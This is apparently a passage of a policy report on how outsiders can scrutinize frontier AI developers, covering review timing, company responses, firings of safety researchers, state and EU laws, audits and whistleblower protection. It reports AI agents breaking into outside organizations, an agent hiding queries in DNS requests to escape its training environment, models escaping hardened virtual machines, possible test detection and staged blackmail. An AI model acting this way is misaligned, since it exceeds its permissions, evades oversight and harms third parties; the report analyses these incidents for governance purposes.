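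The length of a review matters less than whether the company has to wait for it. A reactor stays off until the NRC's staff finish their review, but Anthropic can keep selling a model and train the next one while METR is still reviewing it. Long reviews can also miss the main danger, as the five-year certification of the 737 MAX did.

### Which watchers does speed hurt most?

Rapid model releases would undermine formal hearings most. Even under the NRC's new, faster rules, a standard case should take about nine months. By the time a similar hearing on an AI model ended, its developer could easily have launched three stronger ones, and if the model were already on sale, there would be little left to decide.

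Congressional scrutiny can also take longer than the interval between models. The House inquiry into the 737 MAX took 18 months, and Anthropic launched new models 17 times in the 18 months to early December 2026. The GAO published its chatbot tests months after running them, and the companies can tell senators that they have since replaced the versions it tested. Even if that is true, the replacements could have the same fault.

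Reporters face the same reply, that a newer model has arrived. The public learned in October that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic launched Haiku 5.5 that month. A story about why the company took two months to detect and report the tip would stay relevant longer than one about what Haiku 4.5 did.

Evaluators can work quickly, but only by leaving things out. If a full set of tests takes six weeks and the company allows three, the evaluator must guess which half matters. Analysts who rely on published documents also have to be selective. Mowshowitz's post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, on Don't Worry About the Vase, concentrates on what had changed in a system card of more than 200 pages, because new cards are now so frequent. This is sensible, but it could miss a problem that grows slightly with each model or one that was there from the start.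 And once Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, so nobody outside the company can repeat an earlier test.

Residents near data centres lose the least when a new model replaces an old one, because the building stays in place. But their objections are mostly unrelated to the models.

### Two clocks and a growing backlog

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) treat time as a condition of control in *Who Can Say No?*. They use "temporal capacity" to mean having enough time to notice a problem, challenge a decision and stop it while that can still change the outcome. A supervisor with every legal power still lacks real control if it finishes inspecting a system after the company has replaced it.

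One proposal is for developers to publish two numbers for each new generation of models. "Time to build" runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. "Time to check" is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review it specified in advance. Developers would also publish a rule listing the work that must be finished before the next major step, such as resolving specified uncertainties and reviewing serious incidents.

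The two numbers are only a warning sign. Rosenbacke and colleagues see no reason why checking must take less time than building, since a short review can be better than a long one. They are more concerned about "review debt", which builds up when a company trains or releases a new model before anyone has properly assessed the important problems found in the last one. As an invented example, if reviewers raised ten serious questions about each model and settled seven before the next one arrived, 15 questions would still be open after five models.

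OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face break-in supports their concern. If the company's own staff needed about two months to understand what its agents' unauthorized traffic meant, outsiders could easily need longer.

Companies could manipulate both numbers, for example by starting the building clock late or defining the review narrowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to keep the clocks, though each company would keep its own until one exists. At first, they ask companies only to publish the numbers. A binding pause would come later, by contract, once enough developers had agreed to it. They have not tested the scheme, and three of the four work on tools for this kind of decision review. Still, publishing the numbers would cost little and show how much time independent reviewers need, which is very hard to find out now.

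### Could outsiders scrutinize the company instead?

If each model closely resembles the last, outsiders do not need to start again every ten weeks. Anthropic relies on this argument. According to METR, it argued in 2025 that its assessment of sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 also covered future models within a stated scope. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying traits.

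Three weeks later, the August risk report raised the company's estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Reusing a conclusion about one model for the next saves time but repeats any mistake in it. The August report lists as a limitation that Anthropic's models might change suddenly in capability or behaviour as they get larger.

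It can also be hard to tell how similar two models are. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested after the break-in, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The two organizations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested. If the models only detected the test, they may be more like Mythos 5 than their results suggest.

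The argument is much stronger for a company's practices. Its methods of isolating tests, monitoring agents and responding to alerts apply to many models, and they caused or prolonged several of the 2026 incidents. METR's pilot at four developers took this approach, which URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* describes as "entity-based (not model-specific)". METR gathered evidence until March 16 and published on May 19. Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 by then, but a weakness in how the company monitored agents would probably have affected those models too.

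Studying the company can also be quicker than studying its models. On November 5, METR, which had a high level of access, published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October. It published its review of the July models' risks from automated research the same day, 113 days after the date that review covered.

Scrutinizing companies therefore solves a large part of the problem, but outsiders still have to test individual models. Even a well-run company can train a model with a dangerous new ability, and examining the company's procedures does not show how strong that ability is.

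### Can AI speed up the checking?

AI already makes possible some checks that people could not do alone. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts in its second search for break-ins. A person who spent five minutes on each transcript and worked 1,900 hours a year would need about 400 years to read them all.

However, the first search also used AI, and it missed the January break-in. Anthropic had chosen that method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The model involved in the break-in was an early version of Opus 4.6. By the time Anthropic found the case in August, it had already launched Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5.

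AI also speeds up the building of new models, so faster checking helps only if it keeps up. Tests also become less useful as models improve. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become saturated, meaning models scored so well that the tests could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Someone then has to design a harder test and check that it measures the right thing, because running the old one faster doesn't solve the problem.

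### Do delays give outsiders time?

Developers have sometimes slowed down on their own. Anthropic at first considered its Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release (Nolan, 2026). It released Fable 5, with added safeguards, 63 days after the restricted preview. According to Reuters, OpenAI in September shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

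Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company also paused general release of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

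The six-week delay is less than half as long as the 97 days between Anthropic's July position and METR's October review. The company will make up some of the delay through smaller-scale research, and it will decide for itself whether it has made enough progress to start in January. The delay will help outsiders only if they can use it to examine the company's work.

Anthropic has also promised not to use a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research during its first 14 days. METR's quickest review of Opus 4.6 took longer. Amodei recommends that legislation require more than 60 days, which might be enough for such a review if the reviewers had access from the start.

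Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers delays on this scale far too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. That estimate depends on how hard it is to make superintelligent AI safe, which is a much harder problem than finishing a review on time. A delay of a few months could give outsiders enough time to check what a company has done, even if it is far too short for anyone to learn how to control what the company builds next.

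## How have AI developers responded to outside scrutiny?

More time between models helps only if companies act on what outsiders find. AI developers have changed some policies after criticism, and several have published unflattering accounts of their own failures. But OpenAI has sent subpoenas to its critics and fired the employee who dealt with its outside investigators. People with money in AI have also campaigned against politicians who want to regulate it.

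### Corrections, and whether they lasted

OpenAI's best-known correction was to stop making departing staff choose between keeping their shares and being free to criticize the company. Altman confirmed in the summer of 2024 that the terms were gone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The change seems to have lasted, since three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 published a critical letter about a week later. Altman also repeated a promise to spend at least 20 percent of the company's computing power on safety, which Jan Leike, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had accused the company of breaking. Departing staff can read their own contracts, but it is much harder to tell whether OpenAI kept this promise because outsiders can't see how a company allocates its computing power.

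Outsiders also influenced who controls OpenAI, which began as a non-profit. In late 2024 it proposed that the non-profit give up control of the business. Former employees and charities objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics, still considers the final arrangement a major loss for the public, but acknowledges that the non-profit kept a critical responsibility. The coalition calls the Hugging Face break-in the arrangement's most significant test so far. It is unclear how much the non-profit's oversight mattered then. In September 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal was still asking OpenAI when its Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches.

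Governments got changes faster because they could delay a release. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners under pressure from the Trump administration, and Altman said the company made many changes during its talks with US officials, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Anthropic added cybersecurity safeguards before the US government lifted export controls on two of its models.

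OpenAI's response to the break-in shows how a correction can fail even when the company is sincere. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a new alarm procedure that the company announced in August. Monitors would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to stop the run. OpenAI estimated that its new controls would add about 20 percent to the computing needed for some parts of training.

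The procedure failed about a month later. On September 20, an agent in training could not identify the author of an article with the tools it had. It found a way to hide questions in DNS requests (the lookups that turn web addresses into numbers) and pass them to a public chatbot outside its training environment. It tested the channel by asking for the capital of France. OpenAI said its monitoring had detected the activity within 15 minutes, but the run did not stop automatically, staff were confused about whether to stop it, and nobody shut it down for two and a half hours. A separate monitor for unusual DNS traffic did not cover that environment. OpenAI then rebuilt the environment to run offline.

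The non-profits METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from July 21 to August 11 and found vulnerabilities. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), OpenAI told METR that it had patched those affecting its production systems, but METR had not checked. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's word that these vulnerabilities are fixed.

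Companies can also weaken precautions while they are under scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to restore the promises to pause that it weakened in the third version of its safety framework. The Financial Times reported that, within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

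### What prompted the disclosures?

Outsiders prompted much of what Anthropic disclosed about its break-ins. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to conduct its first search, and Anthropic found another case while preparing for METR.

OpenAI's reasons for its two pauses in 2026 are harder to separate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The same day, the company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had already committed in its published safety framework to pausing at the Critical level, so that commitment may have influenced the pauses as much as the criticism did.

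The second pause came in late September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* also reports that Transluce, an outside evaluator, had found apparent OpenAI agents trying to hack a Department of Education site. However, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the September 20 escape. The company's own monitors had caught that escape, so outside pressure was probably not the immediate cause of the pause.

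Outside researchers found incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed to the public. According to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), they discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had known about the site by June. By mid-September OpenAI had acknowledged about 24 incidents and notified dozens of affected parties, and it expected its full review to take months. OpenAI could no longer count on keeping the incidents private because its agents had left traces on other people's websites.

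OpenAI also had commercial reasons to slow down. The week Altman discussed a coordinated pause with staff, the company stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT subscription because it was short of computing power (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Later that month, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, citing concerns raised by its own researchers. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, pointed out that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

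OpenAI's later account of the repairs, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, was fairly candid. Published on October 23, it describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its new defences. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet, and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. By then the company had resumed frontier training.

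### Subpoenas to critics

In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, who wanted to stop it from becoming a conventional company. OpenAI used the case to subpoena at least seven non-profits that had criticized it. One was Encode, a small group that had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring and was campaigning for California's SB 53.

In October 2025, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had served him at home with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI sought his private communications about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. It also subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, though his group had taken no part in the underlying lawsuit. Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group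 had contacted about the company's restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had joined the litigation by filing its brief and should expect ordinary legal questions. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

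OpenAI had a reasonable case for asking Encode about its funding, since Musk was a rival as well as the plaintiff. That rivalry does not explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill or the Midas Project's contacts with reporters. Responding to a subpoena takes money and lawyers' time, and Johnston said the subpoena also made insurers unwilling to cover his group, the Midas Project. The group still went on to accuse OpenAI of breaking its safety framework in 2026. But sources might have been less willing to talk to the group if they learned that OpenAI had asked for a list of its contacts.

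### The dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

OpenAI has said little about why it fired the three researchers. It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but that the company did not link the firings to METR.

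The researchers gave three separate accounts:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, verbally but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he said.
- **Balesni** was working with outsiders on an agreement between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.
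- **Wang** said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied leaking information about Astra to a news outlet. Two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

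OpenAI had invited METR in, so the argument over METR is about how the communication took place. The company had closely controlled METR's earlier work. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. The Hugging Face investigation probably needed quicker and less formal contact. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, and that they followed the rules in place at the time. OpenAI says the policies were clear.

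OpenAI may be right that someone broke a rule. Companies give evaluators access on the understanding that they will keep confidential information secret, and disappearing messages make it hard to check whether they have. But OpenAI has not published the rule or described the breach, so outsiders cannot judge whether the punishment was fair.

The effect on the remaining staff may matter more than who was right. Many OpenAI employees evidently felt safe disagreeing with the company's pace before the dismissals, since 394 had signed a public petition for slower AI development. Wang thought staff would conclude from the firings that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because it comes from the people OpenAI fired, and employees who have become afraid to talk to METR are unlikely to say so.

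Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end or restrict METR's work. On September 12, Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In late October, OpenAI was still finalizing contracts with outside assessors, while METR was already working inside Anthropic.

### Money against regulation

People in the AI industry have also tried to stop legislators from giving outsiders more power. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes most state regulation of AI, announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. By February 2026 Meta had put about $65 million into separate groups to influence state elections. These totals predate most of the spending on the November elections.

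Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Some of the ads against him barely mentioned AI and instead attacked his former job at the software company Palantir. Other legislators could easily conclude that sponsoring a similar bill would bring attack ads against them too, whether or not voters cared about the bill.

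The industry is divided, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. It is also difficult to call all the spending against regulation a response to scrutiny, since companies have many other reasons to oppose regulation. Unlike the dismissals, this spending does not directly reduce what a developer learns about its own failures, but it could do so indirectly by defeating laws that would make companies look for them.

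### Do candid developers pay for it?

Several companies have faced bad publicity or official demands after reporting on their own models. What they published next gives some indication of whether this discouraged them:

| What the company disclosed | Reaction | What it published next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in a staged test (Anthropic, May 2025) | Alarmed headlines | A study of the same behaviour in 16 models from several companies |
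| Agents broke into Hugging Face (OpenAI, July 2026) | Questions from House Democrats, then a Senate inquiry | A fuller report, alongside METR's |
| Claude broke into three organizations (Anthropic, July 2026) | Questions from House Democrats | A fourth break-in, then other unintended actions on real websites |
| Astra was "less monitorable" than earlier models (OpenAI, September 2026) | A letter from Senator Blumenthal six days later | Incidents on government websites, then the September 20 escape |

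The Astra case is the clearest example of an official using a company's candour against it. Blumenthal quoted OpenAI's admission that the model was harder to monitor and asked why the company had released it anyway. The question was fair, but OpenAI could have avoided it by saying nothing about monitoring. His letter also relied on information OpenAI had not volunteered, including the German website and a New York Times report that it had given the outside investigators data for only one week.

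Other officials were angrier about delay than about the incidents. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, complained that in June an agent had entered a system connected to the country's public health insurance, and that OpenAI had not told the government until September. He called the timing and manner of the notification unacceptable. The Philadelphia police made a similar complaint about Anthropic. Such complaints give companies a reason to report sooner.

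Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic clearly published less after these reactions, and there is no good evidence that their rivals did. But the table can include only companies that had already chosen to disclose something. If an executive at another developer read Blumenthal's letter and removed a paragraph from a system card, nobody outside the company would know. The closest allegation concerns a different subject. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, an OpenAI economics researcher named Cunningham left after accusing the company of holding back research. OpenAI denied this and said it had expanded its economic research.

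### Where scrutiny has been likely to help

Scrutiny probably gave companies a reason to report the break-ins, because victims and researchers could discover them independently. It gives them less reason to report faults that stay inside the company, such as a model whose reasoning has become harder to monitor. Disclosing such a fault may bring a letter from a senator, which the developer could probably avoid by saying nothing.

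Outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI's 24 incidents reflect careless training, a thorough search, or both. The posts on the German website and Transluce's findings are valuable because OpenAI did not control them. But this evidence exists only because the agents got out of OpenAI's computers, so outsiders can learn little from it about a developer whose agents have misbehaved only on its own computers.

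The record is worst on stating in advance what will be punished. An American pilot can look up which mistakes the aviation reporting system protects, but an AI developer has no such list and may have to answer to a senator, the FTC or nobody. Its employees need clear rules too. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out exactly how staff may work with outside safety groups, and OpenAI could do so without conceding anything about the dismissals.

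## What would give outsiders the standing, access and money to scrutinize AI developers?

OpenAI could publish clear rules on talking to outside evaluators, but it could change them at any time, whereas laws are harder to change. California and the European Union already require developers to disclose more about safety than before, and protect some of the people who report dangers. New York will follow in January 2027. But outsiders still have no right to a hearing about a frontier AI model, and these laws provide no money to prepare for one.

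### The laws in force

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble SB 53, and the amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that sets out how to meet those duties. Meta refused to sign the code but must still meet the duties.

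| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Safety frameworks and a report on each new model | Much the same | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where these help to reduce risk |
| What only officials see | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
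| Who enforces the law | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. When it reports on a new model, it must summarize its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It may publish this report on the day of release, leaving outsiders no time to object beforehand. If it removes sensitive passages, it must generally describe the kind of information removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. A court or a committee with subpoena power could therefore obtain the removed text years later.

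Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and can't be obtained through public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor may see them, possibly without details that companies call trade secrets. From 2027 the office will produce an annual summary, but it won't name companies, so it won't help customers judge which developers are riskier.

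California trusts companies to design their own precautions and relies on public bodies to check the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls this approach a critical first step. The state still has to build up the organizations that could do the checking.

### Who may complain?

Anyone can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but it doesn't have to review those from anyone else. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. If the accusation was correct, OpenAI also broke state law, but the group could only ask the attorney general to act.

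Europeans can complain to a national authority, and businesses that build products on a model can complain to the Commission's AI Office. The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the office to a dangerous model. The Commission can then demand information or test the model itself. These alerts are the closest equivalent in current AI law to a contention in a nuclear case, because they put a specific, supported objection before a body with the power to act on it. But the Commission chooses the scientists, and it does not have to act on their alerts.

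Three bills in Congress would go further, though none is law. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They offer outsiders different things:

| Bill | Who checks the models | What outsiders would gain |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A formal decision before each release of an advanced model |
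| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | Independent checks, but no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | A way to hold developers liable when models take unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could help outsiders more than its evaluators would, because a victim who sues can usually demand documents. Hugging Face could have used such a rule against OpenAI. But victims can sue only if they know what happened to them, and at least two of the organizations that Claude broke into had not noticed. Most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, during which Anthropic would launch about eight stronger models at its 2026 pace.

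The MONITOR Act comes closer to nuclear licensing, because it would create a decision for outsiders to contest. Congress would still have to give them a right to be heard before the regulator decided. The usual test for standing would work poorly, because so many people share the danger. A law could instead name the groups entitled to take part, such as hospitals, banks and the maintainers of widely used software, much as Alaska's citizens' council reserves seats for local interests.

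### How far should auditors see?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside experts with access to confidential material should verify what developers claim and compare their practices with published standards. The audits would cover the whole company, including its security and internal deployment. The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify:

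- **Level 1** matches the best practice of early 2026. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information, so they depend less on the company's statements and can assess the company as a whole. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
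- **Level 3** leaves auditors with fewer assumptions to take on trust. Nobody can yet do this.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter. Nobody can do this yet either.

The grades would help readers tell METR's lightweight October review of Anthropic from its November assessments, for which it had much deeper access. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Under that rule, a judgement that relied on the limits of Anthropic's July models would have expired when a stronger model came out.

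Several of the people behind the proposal work for organizations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they could gain from a law requiring audits. Others want such a law too. In September a coalition of campaign groups organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Senate leaders to make independent audits mandatory. The Massachusetts senate has passed a requirement for independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but the provision will lapse on January 5 unless the lower house accepts it (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

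Developers can reasonably object that each extra reader might leak dangerous information. The nuclear industry faces the same problem with documents on plant security, which could help a saboteur. The NRC can show these documents to intervenors who need them for their case and pass a background check, and it restricts how intervenors may use them. For AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarize it. These precautions reduce the risk of a leak but don't eliminate it.

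### Testing without an invitation

Only a few approved teams will ever conduct deep audits. Other researchers have to test the public product, and the company can close their accounts for doing so. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Researchers who lost access could appeal. Companies could also let a university or another neutral body decide who qualifies, which would make it harder for companies to reward friendly researchers and shut out critics.

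Longpre and colleagues followed this in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a central body to pass each report to every developer it might affect. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, but a researcher who tells one company has no easy way to warn the rest.

Software security offers a partial precedent. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal law against hacking. But the policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It also barely addresses someone who persuades a chatbot to plan an attack without breaking into any system.

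The EU code goes further by requiring developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Companies that sign the code promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided the evaluators do not, for example, misuse customers' data or endanger the public. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days. The company still chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria.

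### Protecting the people inside

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks. They can report to the attorney general, to federal authorities or within the company, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the channel and the requirement to post notices of employees' rights.

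California's SB 53 generally protects whistleblowers who raise a concern about danger only if the possible harm exceeds 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who fears that an AI agent will break into one company's network may not be covered. The law also leaves out contractors, who do much of the safety testing, whereas New York's general employment law covers them, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

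Federal law offers little to private employees who warn of a danger that breaks no law. A Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security. In June 2026 its sponsor, Chuck Grassley, and Chris Coons offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, adding contractors. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, support these proposals but find several gaps in them:

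- The bills stop a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against a whistleblower, but they let it keep asking staff to sign one. Many employees do not know that such an agreement is unenforceable, so it can silence them anyway. In finance, the Securities and Exchange Commission can punish a firm just for imposing the agreement, and one firm paid $18 million.
- Unpaid outside testers get no protection.
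- The bills do not say clearly whether taking back an employee's shares counts as retaliation. That was the threat OpenAI held over departing staff until 2024.

The dismissals at OpenAI in October suggest another gap in the federal proposals, which mainly protect people who report to their employer or the government. METR is neither, so the proposals would probably not have covered a dispute about how Korbak communicated with it. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, would protect staff who go public after other channels have failed, or when the danger is serious and imminent. European law already has a similar rule. Congress could also protect good-faith communication with any evaluator the company has invited in.

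These laws protect people who report their employer. Aviation's reporting system also protects pilots who admit their own mistakes. AI has no equivalent, so an engineer who left an internet connection open during a test has little legal protection for admitting it.

### Who should pay the auditors?

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Half of the 473 factories in the experiment kept this system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and remeasured some of the pollution to check their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and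 the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Rechecking audit results would also be harder in AI, where two competent teams may disagree about how dangerous a model is. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that auditors behave differently when the company they audit does not choose or pay them.

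The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar system for AI, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to companies, and charge developers a fee to pay for the work. The fee would be optional, however, and developers with serious problems to hide would have little reason to opt in. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a shared fund run by a non-profit, with rules on which assessors qualify.

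A June draft of the federal legislation by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which led to the FRONTIER Act, would have required audits twice a year and shielded auditors from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A shield makes it safer for auditors to criticize a powerful client, but it could also weaken their incentives by protecting those who miss something obvious. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice.

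If companies no longer choose their own auditors, whoever chooses instead may also have favourites. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have already been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. An administration that disliked these evaluators could refuse to accredit them. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent of the president.

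People who change jobs create a subtler problem, which a waiting period between jobs could reduce. One person who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

### A paid opponent

Unlike an auditor, who is supposed to be neutral, an intervenor argues a case. Congress has barred the NRC from paying intervenors since the early 1990s, but California's utility regulator awards them compensation. A group that represents customers can claim the cost of its lawyers and experts if it made a "substantial contribution" to a decision and would otherwise have struggled to afford to take part. The utility pays the award, then recovers the money through customers' bills. The state also has a permanent Public Advocates Office, whose staff can demand information from utilities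 and argue for lower bills.

A public advocate for AI could combine the two:

1. Once a year, a regulator would review how each large developer tests, isolates and monitors its models.
2. The advocate's staff, after background checks, would read the full versions of the company's reports, including the incidents.
3. The advocate would file specific objections with supporting evidence. The company would have to answer them by a fixed date.
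4. Outside groups could file objections too, and claim their experts' costs if the regulator found their evidence useful, even if they lost.
5. The regulator would rule in writing and publish as much of its reasoning as it safely could.

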